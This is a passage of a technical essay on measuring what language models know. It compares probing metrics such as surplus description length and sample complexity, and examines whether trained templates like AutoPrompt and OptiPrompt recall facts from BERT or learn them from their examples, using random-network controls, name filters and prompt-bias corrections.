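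| MNIST | CIFAR network | Raw pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, $n = 60$ | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length, $n = 60$ | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Validation loss, $n = 31{,}936$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, $n = 31{,}936$ | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| Sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

With 60 images, the VAE is best on both older measures. With 31,936, it has the worst validation loss, and the CIFAR network is clearly best. The VAE's eight numbers are probably easy to learn from but leave out details that matter once a probe has seen enough images. The VAE still comes second on description length with the larger set, because that measure also counts how well it did with few images.

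The new measures cannot rank the three representations at $n = 60$, because none of the probes is near the tolerance. At $n = 31{,}936$ they rank the CIFAR network first. Surplus description length cannot rank the VAE against the pixels, as with A and B, because the VAE's lower bound of 1,705 is below the pixels' 1,837.

The second experiment used the part-of-speech task and the probe from Voita and Titov's study, with ELMo's three layers as the representations. Layer 0 contains context-independent word vectors. The tolerance was again 0.1.

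| Parts of speech | ELMo layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, $n = 461$ | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Description length, $n = 461$ | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Validation loss, $n = 474{,}838$ | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Description length, $n = 474{,}838$ | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Sample complexity | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

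Layer 0 is best by description length with 461 labelled words, and layer 1 is best with 474,838. Voita and Titov, who used about 950,000 words, also found layer 1 best. Their result was stable when they changed the probe or the random seed, but it could still change with the amount of data.

The evidence about validation loss is weaker here. Layer 1 is slightly ahead of layer 0 at both sizes, though they almost tie at 461 words. Layer 0 has the smaller area under the loss curve, so it must have had the lower loss at some smaller size. The ranking by validation loss therefore also reverses, but few researchers would choose a layer based on so little data.

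Some of the new measures' figures also look more exact than they are. To guard against sampling error, an algorithm in the paper's appendix accepts an estimate as final only if the measured loss is at most half the tolerance. The experiments used a looser rule, taking the first measured size at which the loss fell below the tolerance. Under the stricter rule, the results for raw pixels and for ELMo's layers 1 and 2 would all have been lower bounds.

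### Whether a tolerance removes the problem

Once a researcher has chosen a tolerance, more data can't reverse a settled result, but a different tolerance can. If the tolerance in the invented example is a loss of 0.45, A reaches it with two examples and B needs three, so A has the lower sample complexity. A also has the smaller surplus, 0.05 compared with 0.6 for B. With a tolerance of 0.2, B reaches the target first.

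In the MNIST figures too, the ranking by sample complexity depends on the chosen tolerance, as the earlier ranking depended on dataset size. At a tolerance of 0.75, the VAE ranks first because it needs at most 60 images and the other two representations need more. At 0.1, it ranks last.

Whitney and colleagues would reply that the choice of tolerance is explicit and meaningful. An engineer may know that a system must be right 80% of the time, but nobody has a reason to care about exactly 461 labelled words. This is a good argument when a task has a natural standard of success. For research, where it often has none, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the tolerance. That loss depends on how much data the large model had, so a bigger dataset would give a stricter tolerance and perhaps another ranking. They also suggest that a field agree on one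 tolerance for each benchmark, which would at least make results comparable across papers.

Another way to reduce the dependence is to average over many tolerances. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) does this to compare fine-tuning a model with a prompt and fine-tuning it with a new classifier on top. It measures the horizontal distance between the two accuracy curves across the range of accuracies that both reach. On almost all the tasks, the prompt saved the equivalent of hundreds of examples on average.

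Whitney and colleagues concede that their measures also depend on the probe. A larger probe, or one trained differently, produces a different curve. They suggest that future work could combine several probes into one score. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes did better but ranked representations in much the same order, and notes that the order can change under other measures, such as selectivity.

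### When the amount of data is fixed

Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the older measures are sometimes the right ones. A team with 60 labelled digits and no prospect of more should choose the VAE because it gives the lowest loss at that size, whatever the ranking at 31,936 images. If data were unlimited and free, the level at which the curve flattens would matter most, and mutual information would be an appropriate measure.

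The new measures can also be hard to use on a fixed dataset. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, object that surplus description length requires effectively unlimited data and knowledge of the best achievable loss. The second requirement applies to the version that uses the best achievable loss as its baseline, and a researcher who picks a tolerance can avoid it. Their alternative, developed to study whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it, subtracts the loss that the trained model actually reaches:

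$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\,\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th example just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's loss on new data. Anyone can compute this quantity from an ordinary training run. But it again depends on $n$, and it converges to surplus description length only as the amount of data grows without limit.

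Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, keep the usual scores and ask how many examples a comparison needs. Common probing datasets range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000. In their procedure, a researcher runs a small pilot study and measures the difference between two probes. A bound from learning theory then gives the number of examples at which each probe should be within half that difference of its best possible accuracy. In one of their calculations, a probe needs about 40,000 examples to come within five percentage points of its best accuracy. This helps prevent premature conclusions, but it compares probes when more data would barely improve them, so the comparison ignores how quickly a probe can learn from a representation.

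### Templates trained on a fixed number of facts

The objection seems to apply to trained templates too, though this is an inference from experiments on probes. The accuracy that Zhong and colleagues report for OptiPrompt is for one amount of training data, about $n = 800$ facts per relation. A hand-written template corresponds roughly to $n = 0$. These two results can't show whether the trained template would improve with more data, or which of two methods would be more accurate with 50 facts or 5,000. AutoPrompt's low score on capitals may be due to the small number of example facts it had for that relation.

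Shin and colleagues used 10, 100 and 1,000 examples for each of two tasks that don't involve facts. Fine-tuning did better than AutoPrompt at judging the sentiment of film reviews, but with ten examples, AutoPrompt had the better average at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Which method does better therefore depends on the task as well as the amount of data.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) provide more direct evidence in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They used description length to choose among templates for LAMA's facts. For each relation they had about 12 candidates, taken from LAMA and LPAQA, and only five example facts. They tested nine left-to-right models, from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. A template's score measured how well the model predicted each example fact after seeing the earlier ones in the same prompt, averaged over all 120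 possible orders of the facts.

The chosen templates were barely better than random picks and scored 5–7 points below the best ones. Cross-validation, which tests each example after showing the model all the others, did no better. For the largest GPT-3 model, it found the best template 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. Perez and colleagues identified the best templates with many additional facts, which makes the comparison unfair but also shows that five facts were too few to reveal which templates were good. LPAQA's procedure had far more data, about 950 facts per relation.

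Whitney and colleagues' remedy, a tolerance for the probe's loss, applies less well to templates than their objection does. A tolerance makes sense for grammar because more examples teach a probe the rule, so its loss can keep falling. But facts about other people don't usually reveal where Dante was born. If a model never learned a third of the facts in a relation, its template might not reach a strict tolerance with any number of examples, and both new measures would only ever give lower bounds.

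Plotting accuracy against the number of training examples doesn't require choosing a tolerance. Talmor and colleagues did this for fill-in-the-blank questions about reasoning, such as whether a 21-year-old is younger or older than a 35-year-old. They kept the models' internal vectors fixed and trained only the layers that turn those vectors into words, on up to 4,000 examples. RoBERTa-large and a variant of BERT both reached 100%, but before this training RoBERTa-large had scored 98% and the BERT variant 70%. Guessing would give 50%.

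Talmor and colleagues also drew learning curves for prompts with almost all the language removed, such as "24 [MASK] 55", with nonsense words as the answers. Averaged along the curve, RoBERTa scored 51 points higher with full sentences than with these prompts, but the BERT variant scored only 15 points higher. They concluded that the BERT variant had partly learned the task from the examples, which they could not have inferred from its final score of 100%.

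## Do trained templates recall facts or learn them?

Talmor and colleagues plotted a model's whole learning curve, which showed that it had partly learned their task from the examples. Studies of factual templates usually report only a final score, such as OptiPrompt's 48.6% on T-REx. If training a template only helps BERT retrieve what it learned from Wikipedia and books, OptiPrompt's 17.5-point lead over the hand-written templates consists of facts that BERT had learned but those templates failed to retrieve. If the template also learns answers from the example facts, some of that lead isn't evidence of what BERT had learned.

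Researchers train templates on one set of facts and test them on another, but this precaution is enough only if facts about some people or places reveal nothing about others. In Zhong and colleagues' example, knowing that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. People who fill gaps in databases do infer some facts from others, but they use a different relation, such as a person's birthplace to infer their citizenship, whereas a template is trained only on examples of its own relation.

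### What the example facts reveal

Zhong and colleagues tested the assumption by fitting two simple models to the example facts and running them on LAMA's test facts. Neither involves BERT or any other language model. The first always gives the most common answer in a relation's example facts, and it scores 17.3%. (The majority baseline of 22.0% is higher because it uses the most common answers in the test facts.)

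The second is a Naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words in the subject's name. For a subject with words $w_1, \dots, w_k$, it gives each candidate answer $o$ the score

$$P(o) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(w_i \mid o), \qquad P(w \mid o) = \frac{\text{count}(o, w) + 1}{\sum_{v \in V} (\text{count}(o, v) + 1)}$$

Here $P(o)$ is the share of example facts with answer $o$, and $\text{count}(o, w)$ is how often $w$ occurs in the names of subjects with that answer. Adding one to every count keeps an unfamiliar word from reducing a score to zero.

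Suppose that 90 of 800 example facts about manufacturers have the answer Honda and 40 have the answer BMW, and that the word "BMW" appears in the names of all 40 BMW products and no Honda products. The classifier is then asked who makes the BMW E9. After one is added to each count, the counts for the word "BMW" are 41 for BMW and 1 for Honda. The denominators are nearly equal, since both consist mostly of the ones added for some 30,000 vocabulary words. The name therefore favours BMW by about 41 to 1, while the overall frequencies favour Honda by 90 to 40. Combined, they give odds of about 18 to 1 for BMW, so the classifier answers correctly without any fact about the E9.

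| Relations | Most common answer | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| One-to-one | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Many-to-one | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| Many-to-many | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Manufacturer of a product | 8.9% | 62.0% |
| Membership of an organisation | 2.2% | 59.6% |

On memberships, the classifier seems to have learned that a subject with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, belongs to FIFA. The assumption holds for capitals, the only one-to-one relations, where both models get almost nothing right. It fails so badly across all relations that a word-counting program with no knowledge of the world scores more than three-quarters as high as BERT-base with hand-written templates.

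### Templates that favour the common answer

These patterns inflate a template's score only if the template can exploit them. With AutoPrompt's template for the position a person has held, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", BERT-base answers "bishop" for every subject in the test. Bishop is the recorded answer for about 27% of these facts, so the template scores about 27%, compared with 8.0% for the hand-written one. A model that had never read about any of these people would get the same score by answering "bishop" every time, so the higher score doesn't show that BERT knows the positions of some 170 more people, as the lower-bound reading implies.

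The template could not include recorded answers such as "bishop", but "consecrated" evidently worked just as well. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that with unbalanced examples "the prompts often just increase the likelihood of the majority label", and suggest rebalancing the training data.

Zhong and colleagues found six relations in which AutoPrompt's template produces the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Besides "bishop", the answers are "jazz" for genre, "midfielder" for position in a team, "politician" for occupation, "IBM" for employer and "piano" for instrument. These six relations account for about 3.5 of the 11.1 points by which AutoPrompt beats the hand-written templates.

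LPAQA's templates, which are ordinary phrases, do this less often, but they still do it. For positions held, LPAQA changed "[X] has the position of [MASK]" to "[X] has the position of a [MASK]". The added "a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, and the score doubled from 8.0% to 16.1%. Some of this may be a fair correction, since "a" makes it clearer that a noun belongs in the gap. But BERT now answers "bishop" almost twice as often as it should.

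*Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) measures the same tendency without looking at particular answers. It hides the subject of each prompt and checks whether the right answer keeps its place in the model's ranking. The correlation between the right answer's rank with and without the subject was 0.43 for P-tuning and 0.37 for prefix-tuning, which both train vectors as OptiPrompt does. Both correlations are higher than for LAMA's hand-written templates. On the facts that the model got wrong, they rose to 0.48 and 0.39, which suggests that a preference for certain answers also causes some of the errors.

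A second test in the AutoPrompt study also suggests that trained templates learn facts from their examples. On LAMA, hand-written templates scored 31.1% and AutoPrompt's five-trigger templates scored 42.9%. Shin and colleagues also tested on facts from the same collection as their examples, which differs slightly from LAMA's. On those facts, the hand-written templates scored 26.4% and AutoPrompt's scored 45.4%, so AutoPrompt's lead grew from 11.8 points to 19.0. A template fitted to the examples' answers should benefit when the test facts resemble the examples more closely, but better retrieval alone gives no obvious reason for the lead to grow.

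### Training templates on a random network

An untrained network has no facts to recall, so any success with it must come from the example facts. Zhong and colleagues took this idea from the untrained baselines and control tasks used for classifier probes, and trained templates on two damaged versions of BERT-base. In one, every weight was random. In the other, they randomised only the word embeddings, which BERT uses both to read words and to produce them, and kept the trained layers in between. They expected a template to be harder to train on the fully random network, so that this control alone might understate what a template can learn. They also fine-tuned both networks on the example facts, to see how much a method with more freedom could extract. Averaged over the 41 relations, the scores were:

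| | BERT-base as trained | Random embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 25.8% | 21.0% |

OptiPrompt gets 16.6% of facts right with a network that has not been trained on text. Of those 16.6 percentage points, 15.9 come from giving the most common answer in the example facts. On continents, for instance, it scores 72.3% by answering "Antarctica". The network needs no stored facts for this, because the trained vectors only have to push its output towards one word, whatever the subject.

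The languages people speak are an exception. OptiPrompt scores 25.3% on this relation with the fully random network, and the most common answer accounts for only 7.3 points. The network predicts "English" for some people and "French" for others. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the template uses patterns in the names or just produces the two languages in roughly the right proportions.

With random embeddings, AutoPrompt scores 57.5% on continents and about 30% on positions in a team, again by giving the common answer, and almost nothing on most other relations. It can still learn from the examples on the real BERT, even though it scores 0.0% on the fully random network. On the real BERT, the same search finds templates that produce "bishop" or "jazz" for nearly everyone. A trained network already associates "consecrated" with "bishop", so a five-word template can steer it towards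 the common answer, but a random network has no such association. The control therefore shows how much a template can learn without the associations BERT learned in training, which may be less than it learns with them.

For the same reason, subtracting the random network's 16.6% from OptiPrompt's 48.6% doesn't correct the score. The subtraction treats every fact that the random network got right as one that BERT doesn't know. BERT may well know that a particular French novelist spoke French, even though a template that always produced "French" would also be right. The difference, 32.0%, is close to the score of the hand-written templates, so using it as the corrected score would wrongly suggest that training recovered almost nothing.

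The controls are more useful for comparing models. With OptiPrompt, BERT-large leads BERT-base by 1.9 points on the facts used to compare models. With random weights, BERT-large scores slightly lower than BERT-base, at 19.3% against 19.9%. Zhong and colleagues infer that BERT-large probably does store one or two per cent more of the facts, rather than just being better at learning the examples. ALBERT with random weights scores 16.9% with OptiPrompt and 21.1% with fine-tuning, so part of the pretrained ALBERT's gain from fine-tuning may also come from learning the examples.

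### Easy and hard facts

To find out where the gains come from, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA's 34,039 facts into easy and hard ones. The 10,546 easy facts are those that at least one of three models predicted correctly: the Naive Bayes classifier, the fine-tuned network with random weights, or the fine-tuned network with random embeddings. None of the three could predict the other 23,493 from the examples.

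| Template | Easy facts | Gain over hand-written | Hard facts | Gain over hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | – | 24.3% | – |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 5.5 | 25.6% | 1.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7 | 26.7% | 2.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 34.1 | 33.0% | 8.7 |

Averaged over relations, AutoPrompt's improvement over hand-written templates is almost entirely on easy facts, where something other than BERT's knowledge could explain a correct answer. OptiPrompt's improvement is also concentrated on easy facts, but it beats AutoPrompt by an average of 6.3 points on hard facts and 7.4 on easy ones. Counting individual facts, AutoPrompt gets about 4,100 more right than the hand-written templates, about 800 of them hard, and OptiPrompt gets about 6,200 more right, about 2,000 of them hard.

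The gain on hard facts is the best evidence that better templates recover knowledge from BERT. One of these facts is that Francis Hagerup, a Norwegian prime minister, worked in Oslo. LPAQA's template produces "London", which is the most common answer in the examples. AutoPrompt's produces "Copenhagen", and OptiPrompt's produces "Oslo". For William Lyon Mackenzie King, who led Canada, LPAQA's template produces "London", AutoPrompt's produces "Montreal", and OptiPrompt's produces the correct answer, "Ottawa". The Naive Bayes classifier could not have derived Oslo or Ottawa from the example facts, and it answered "London" both times.

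Individual relations show how differently the same training can work:

| Relation | Easy, hand-written | Easy, OptiPrompt | Hard, hand-written | Hard, OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a place | 44.3% | 86.3% | 29.2% | 53.2% |
| Work location | 77.1% | 88.0% | 12.2% | 26.7% |
| Citizenship | 0.0% | 75.1% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Place of birth | 77.2% | 75.2% | 14.4% | 14.0% |
| Position in a team | 1.3% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
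| Musical instrument | 7.8% | 88.1% | 7.5% | 1.4% |

For countries and work locations, OptiPrompt seems to retrieve facts that the hand-written template missed. For birthplaces it adds nothing, perhaps because most texts already use the template's wording, "was born in". For instruments, the overall score triples from 7.6% to 23.6%, but the more important count, the number of hard facts BERT gets right, falls from about 53 to about 10. The trained template produces "piano" so readily that it replaces answers BERT used to get right.

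This also makes the hard facts a harsh test for trained templates. A fact whose answer is the most common one usually ends up in the easy group, so a template that leans towards that answer loses points on the hard group. AutoPrompt's 2.4 points are net of such losses, so it may have recovered more than that.

The hand-written template for citizenship has the same fault as the one for religion, since its wording fits an adjective such as "Danish" but the recorded answer is a noun. Together the two relations account for about a quarter of OptiPrompt's gain on hard facts and more than half of AutoPrompt's. A trained template that gets these answers into the right form has recovered real knowledge, but a person could have fixed the wording without any search. Without these two relations, OptiPrompt still gains just over six points on hard facts and AutoPrompt about one.

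The labels "easy" and "hard" don't show whether BERT knows a given fact. Hand-written templates, which involve no example facts, get 41.5% of the easy facts right, so BERT may have stored many of those. Zhong and colleagues also warn that some hard facts may be predictable from the examples by a method they didn't try. Their own controls probably include some. With random embeddings, OptiPrompt gets 11.8% of the 702 facts about the capitals of countries and regions right, or about 83 facts, but only two facts in this relation are labelled easy. A network that had lost everything it knew about particular words therefore got at least 80 hard facts right. It probably copied a word from the subject, as in "The capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo".

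I think the split supports a modest version of the lower-bound view. Training the templates does help BERT retrieve some facts, but the 17.5-point rise greatly overstates how many. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of the field, called it unclear whether optimised prompts leak new knowledge into the model. It recommended that testers account for both the model's training text and the distribution of answers in the test.

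### Eliciting and teaching in newer models

The same question now comes up about fine-tuning in general. When fine-tuning improves a model's performance on a task, it may have taught the model something or "elicited" an ability the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making already accessible behaviour more likely, and creation as extending what the model can do. This distinction is hard to apply to templates with a one-word blank. "Jazz" was always accessible to BERT, so a template that produces it for every musician counts as elicitation on this definition, even though it retrieves no facts about any of them.

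Donoway and colleagues measure the difference in bits with their excess description length, the total by which a model's losses during training exceed its final loss on new data. These invented losses, in bits, are for two models that start and finish equally good:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Final loss on new data | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the ability | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 bits |
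| Model without it | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17 bits |

A tester who compared only the first and last losses would see no difference. The first model needed little information because it only had to work out which of its abilities the task called for. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which a model could answer with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example may be enough to show which kind of answer the task requires.

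If training elicits an ability, they expect the excess per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows. If training teaches one, the excess per example may rise at first, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of the task's parts. They report this pattern for Llama and Qwen models on arithmetic and reasoning. When they taught a model a related skill beforehand, training on the target task behaved like elicitation, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

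*Bits That Count* applies the measure to tasks including reading comprehension and science questions. It finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to similar performance. In many cases, elicitation takes only a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

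Results like these make it plausible that a short template could draw out much of a model's stored knowledge. But a low bit count wouldn't prove that a factual template had done so, because learning a relation's most common answer also takes only a few bits. Donoway and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't show how a model's predictions improved and isn't a measure of knowledge.

One of their checks, shuffling the labels at random, could be adapted to LAMA. In their test, it cut the excess description length almost to zero, since nothing was left to learn. If a tester shuffled the answers to LAMA's genre facts among the musicians, a template could still learn to answer "jazz", which would be right 55% of the time. The excess remaining after shuffling would therefore show how much of the original figure came from answer frequencies. The check wouldn't separate recall from patterns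 in names, because shuffling destroys both the facts and those patterns.

Another approach is to sort the facts before training. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tunes a model on facts it already knows well and facts it doesn't know. Accuracy on the known facts then shows how well the model has adapted to the form of the question, while accuracy on the unknown facts shows how much it has newly learned. A third group, known facts kept out of training, shows whether the model retains what it knew before. Applied to templates, this design is partly circular, because the tester has to decide in advance which facts BERT knows, and would normally do so with a fill-in-the-blank test.

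Researchers can avoid the circularity by putting the facts into the model themselves. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) does this in controlled fine-tuning experiments, and finds that a model can retrieve a fact when asked in one form and fail when asked in another. A small amount of training on a form of request improved retrieval of facts the model had never seen in that form. Defenders of trained templates say the same thing happens with BERT, but in these experiments the researchers knew the facts were in the model. The paper cautions that learning facts from natural text may involve other mechanisms.

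Recall and learning may also differ only in degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs of disease, with their identification codes. The model learned a pairing sooner if it already had some latent knowledge of it. The paper suggests, while calling the idea somewhat speculative, that training on such a pairing adjusts probabilities the model already has rather than building the link from nothing. A template that moved Florence just ahead of Rome as Conti's birthplace would likewise slightly strengthen an association the model partly had.

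## Does a right answer show that the model knows the fact?

A hand-written template isn't trained on example facts, so when BERT fills the gap correctly, the answer must come from BERT, but it may still be a guess. For example, if BERT correctly gives Italian as the language that Fulvio Tomizza used, it may have learned this from text about Tomizza, or only learned that people called Fulvio tend to speak Italian. LAMA scores both cases as 1, so guesses can make the score overstate how many facts the model has stored.

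### Names that give the answer away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT-base correctly gave French as the language of the actor Jean Marais. Jean is a typical French name, however, so the name alone could have led to this answer. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the model answered Italian. It also gave Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who were all French-speaking actors.

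To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues made LAMA-UHN ("UnHelpfulNames"), the harder version of LAMA on which Jiang's and Zhong's teams also tested their templates. Two filters remove facts from LAMA. The first deletes any fact whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as that Apple makes the Apple Watch. It removes 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The second filter checks people's names. For Jean Marais, it gives BERT the prompt "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]", then repeats it with "Marais". If French is among BERT's top three predictions for either name, the filter deletes the fact. The prompt uses "city" instead of "language" for birthplaces, and "country" for nationalities. The filter removes 63% of the facts about languages people used and 56% of those about nationality.

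In Zhong and colleagues' test, the filters cut BERT-base's score on T-REx from 31.1% to 21.8% with hand-written templates and from 48.6% to 38.4% with OptiPrompt. The filters remove only about a fifth of the facts, so BERT-base must have done much better on those than on the rest. Always giving a relation's most common answer, whatever the subject, scores 23.8% on the filtered set. BERT-base with hand-written templates does slightly worse than this strategy on the filtered set, though it did nine points better than it on the full set.

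Another of Poerner and colleagues' experiments makes it unlikely that the deleted facts were simply easier. They replaced the subject's name in the prompt with a single vector that stood for the person or thing, so BERT had no name to guess from. They took the vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a separate program trained on Wikipedia's text and links, and converted them to fit BERT's embeddings. On T-REx and Google-RE combined, the filters cut ordinary BERT-base's score from 29.2% to 20.2%, but the score of the version that used only vectors fell just from 29.1% to 28.2%. The deleted facts were hardly any easier for a model that wasn't given the names. The 28.2% doesn't measure BERT's own knowledge, though, because the vectors also contain information from Wikipedia.

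The 21.8% figure is not a corrected count of what BERT knows either. BERT may well have learned that Jean Marais spoke French, and the filter removes him only because a right answer about him is poor evidence of whether BERT knows that fact.

### Skewed answers

A model can also score well by giving common answers. The stricter score that Jiang and colleagues calculated reduces this advantage. If $O$ is the set of distinct answers in a relation, $n_o$ the number of facts with answer $o$, and $c_o$ the number of those that the model gets right, the score for the relation is

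$$\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{o \in O} \frac{c_o}{n_o}$$

In an invented example, 60 of 100 people speak French, 30 speak Russian and 10 speak Danish. A model that always answers "French" has an ordinary accuracy of 60%. Its stricter score, which averages the accuracy for each language, is 33%, because it gets every French speaker right and everyone else wrong. A model that is right about half the speakers of each language scores 50% on both measures, so it ranks below the first model on ordinary accuracy but above it on the stricter score.

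On T-REx with hand-written templates, the stricter score widens BERT-base's lead over the majority baseline from 9.1 to 20.6 points, so repeating one answer per relation can't explain most of its success. But the stricter score still rewards guessing from names, because such guesses vary with the name, such as Italian for Fulvio and Swedish for Tommy. It is also noisier, since an answer that is correct for one fact counts as much as one that is correct for hundreds.

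### Templates that favour an answer whatever the subject

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, changed the test facts instead of the scoring. Their dataset, WIKI-UNI, has the same 41 relations as LAMA and is about the same size, but within each relation, every answer is correct for the same number of facts. If BERT's predictions depended mainly on the subjects of the facts, they should have become much more varied, as the answers did.

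| Hand-written templates, BERT-large | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by a relation's five most common recorded answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts covered by BERT's five most common predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT gave nearly the same few answers on both datasets. For more than half of the relations, its predictions on the two had a correlation above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. This held for templates from LAMA, LPAQA and AutoPrompt.

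Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded BERT's probabilities for the second gap. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for real subjects in WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the template largely determines which answers are likely and the subject has a moderate influence.

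This could also explain why some templates do better than others. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, "[X] used to work in [MASK]" scored 11.0% and "[X] was born in [MASK]" 40.3%. The second template expresses the wrong relation, but its predictions are distributed much more like LAMA's recorded answers when the subject is hidden. Cao and colleagues measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, of 19.1 for the first template and 2.2 for the second.

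These results don't show that every right answer was a guess. A model that knew half of the birthplaces and answered "London" for the rest would also produce similar totals on both datasets. The score may also have fallen to 16.5% partly because a dataset with evenly spread answers contains more rare ones, and BERT probably learned fewer facts about those. That score is still about ten times the 1.7% that a single fixed answer per relation could get on WIKI-UNI.

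Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, tried to remove the template's influence. They ran each prompt twice, once with the subject and once with a mask token in its place. They subtracted the network's final vector at the gap in the second run from the one in the first, and used the result to choose the answer. BERT could choose only among words of the right type, such as cities, so the scores are higher than in LAMA's own test. The second column shows the accuracy of always giving the word that the template makes most likely when the subject is hidden.

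| Template, BERT-base | Favoured word only, LAMA | LAMA | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 5.2% | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| LPAQA | 6.4% | 38.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5% | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5% | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

The correction lowers every score on LAMA, where common answers are often right, and raises every score on WIKI-UNI, where they rarely are. A template's bias can therefore hide what a model knows, as well as make it seem to know more than it does. With the template "[X] is developed by [MASK]", BERT answered "Intel" for both DirectX and Apple's iChat. After the correction, it answered "Apple" for iChat. It also changed its answer for the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask from "forward" to "goaltender", which is correct.

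After the correction, OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates on LAMA shrinks from 12.6 points to 1.7. Part of this drop may be overcorrection, because the method makes a favoured answer less likely for every subject, including those for which BERT had learned that the answer was true.

### Template bias as a causal problem

*Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses causal analysis to explain why such biases distort comparisons between models. The model and the test share some causes, so a score can depend on how well the two happen to match, which makes it hard to tell how much of the score is due to the model.

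The way people phrase things, including which names they use, influences both the text a model learns from and the templates that testers write. BERT-large completes "The capital of the U.S. is [MASK]" with "Washington", but answers "Chicago" when the prompt has "America" instead.

A model's score can also depend on whether it trained on the source of the facts. LAMA's facts match passages in Wikipedia, which BERT trained on and GPT-2 did not. BERT-large led GPT-2-medium by 16.5 points on the relations tested. The lead fell to 9.4 points after both models trained further on the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA's facts. It fell to 11.0 points when both trained further on web text instead, mainly because BERT's score dropped by six points.

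In causal analysis, a connection of this kind is a "backdoor path". One such path runs from the model back to its training text, from there to the way people phrase things, and then forward through the template to the score. The standard remedy is to average over the variables that carry the unwanted influence. For model $m$ and relation $r$, the corrected estimate of performance $E$ is

$$P(E \mid do(M = m), R = r) = \sum_{p} \sum_{x} P(p, x)\, P(E \mid m, r, p, x)$$

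Here $p$ is a template, $x$ is a test fact with specific names for its subject and object, and $P(p, x)$ is the weight of that pair. The expression $do(M = m)$ means that the tester sets the model to $m$, so its usual connections with the test no longer affect the result.

Suppose model A scores 60% with one template and 20% with another, while model B scores 45% with both. A tester would rank A higher using only the first template, but B higher using only the second. If the templates have equal weights, A averages 40% and B ranks higher. If the first template has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, A averages 48% and ranks higher.

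Cao and colleagues' correction gives all templates and names equal weight and estimates the sum from a sample. They ranked eight models on 1,000 random sets of 20 relations. The most common ranking of all eight models appeared in 5.5% of runs when each run used a random template and random names, 25.5% with LAMA's own templates and names, and 68.5% with the correction.

A more stable ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. The equal weights are an assumption, and Cao and colleagues say they are not proposing a universally correct test. Their procedure varies the wording and the names but takes all its facts from LAMA, so models trained on Wikipedia keep their advantage. It also gives a lucky guess the same credit as a stored fact.

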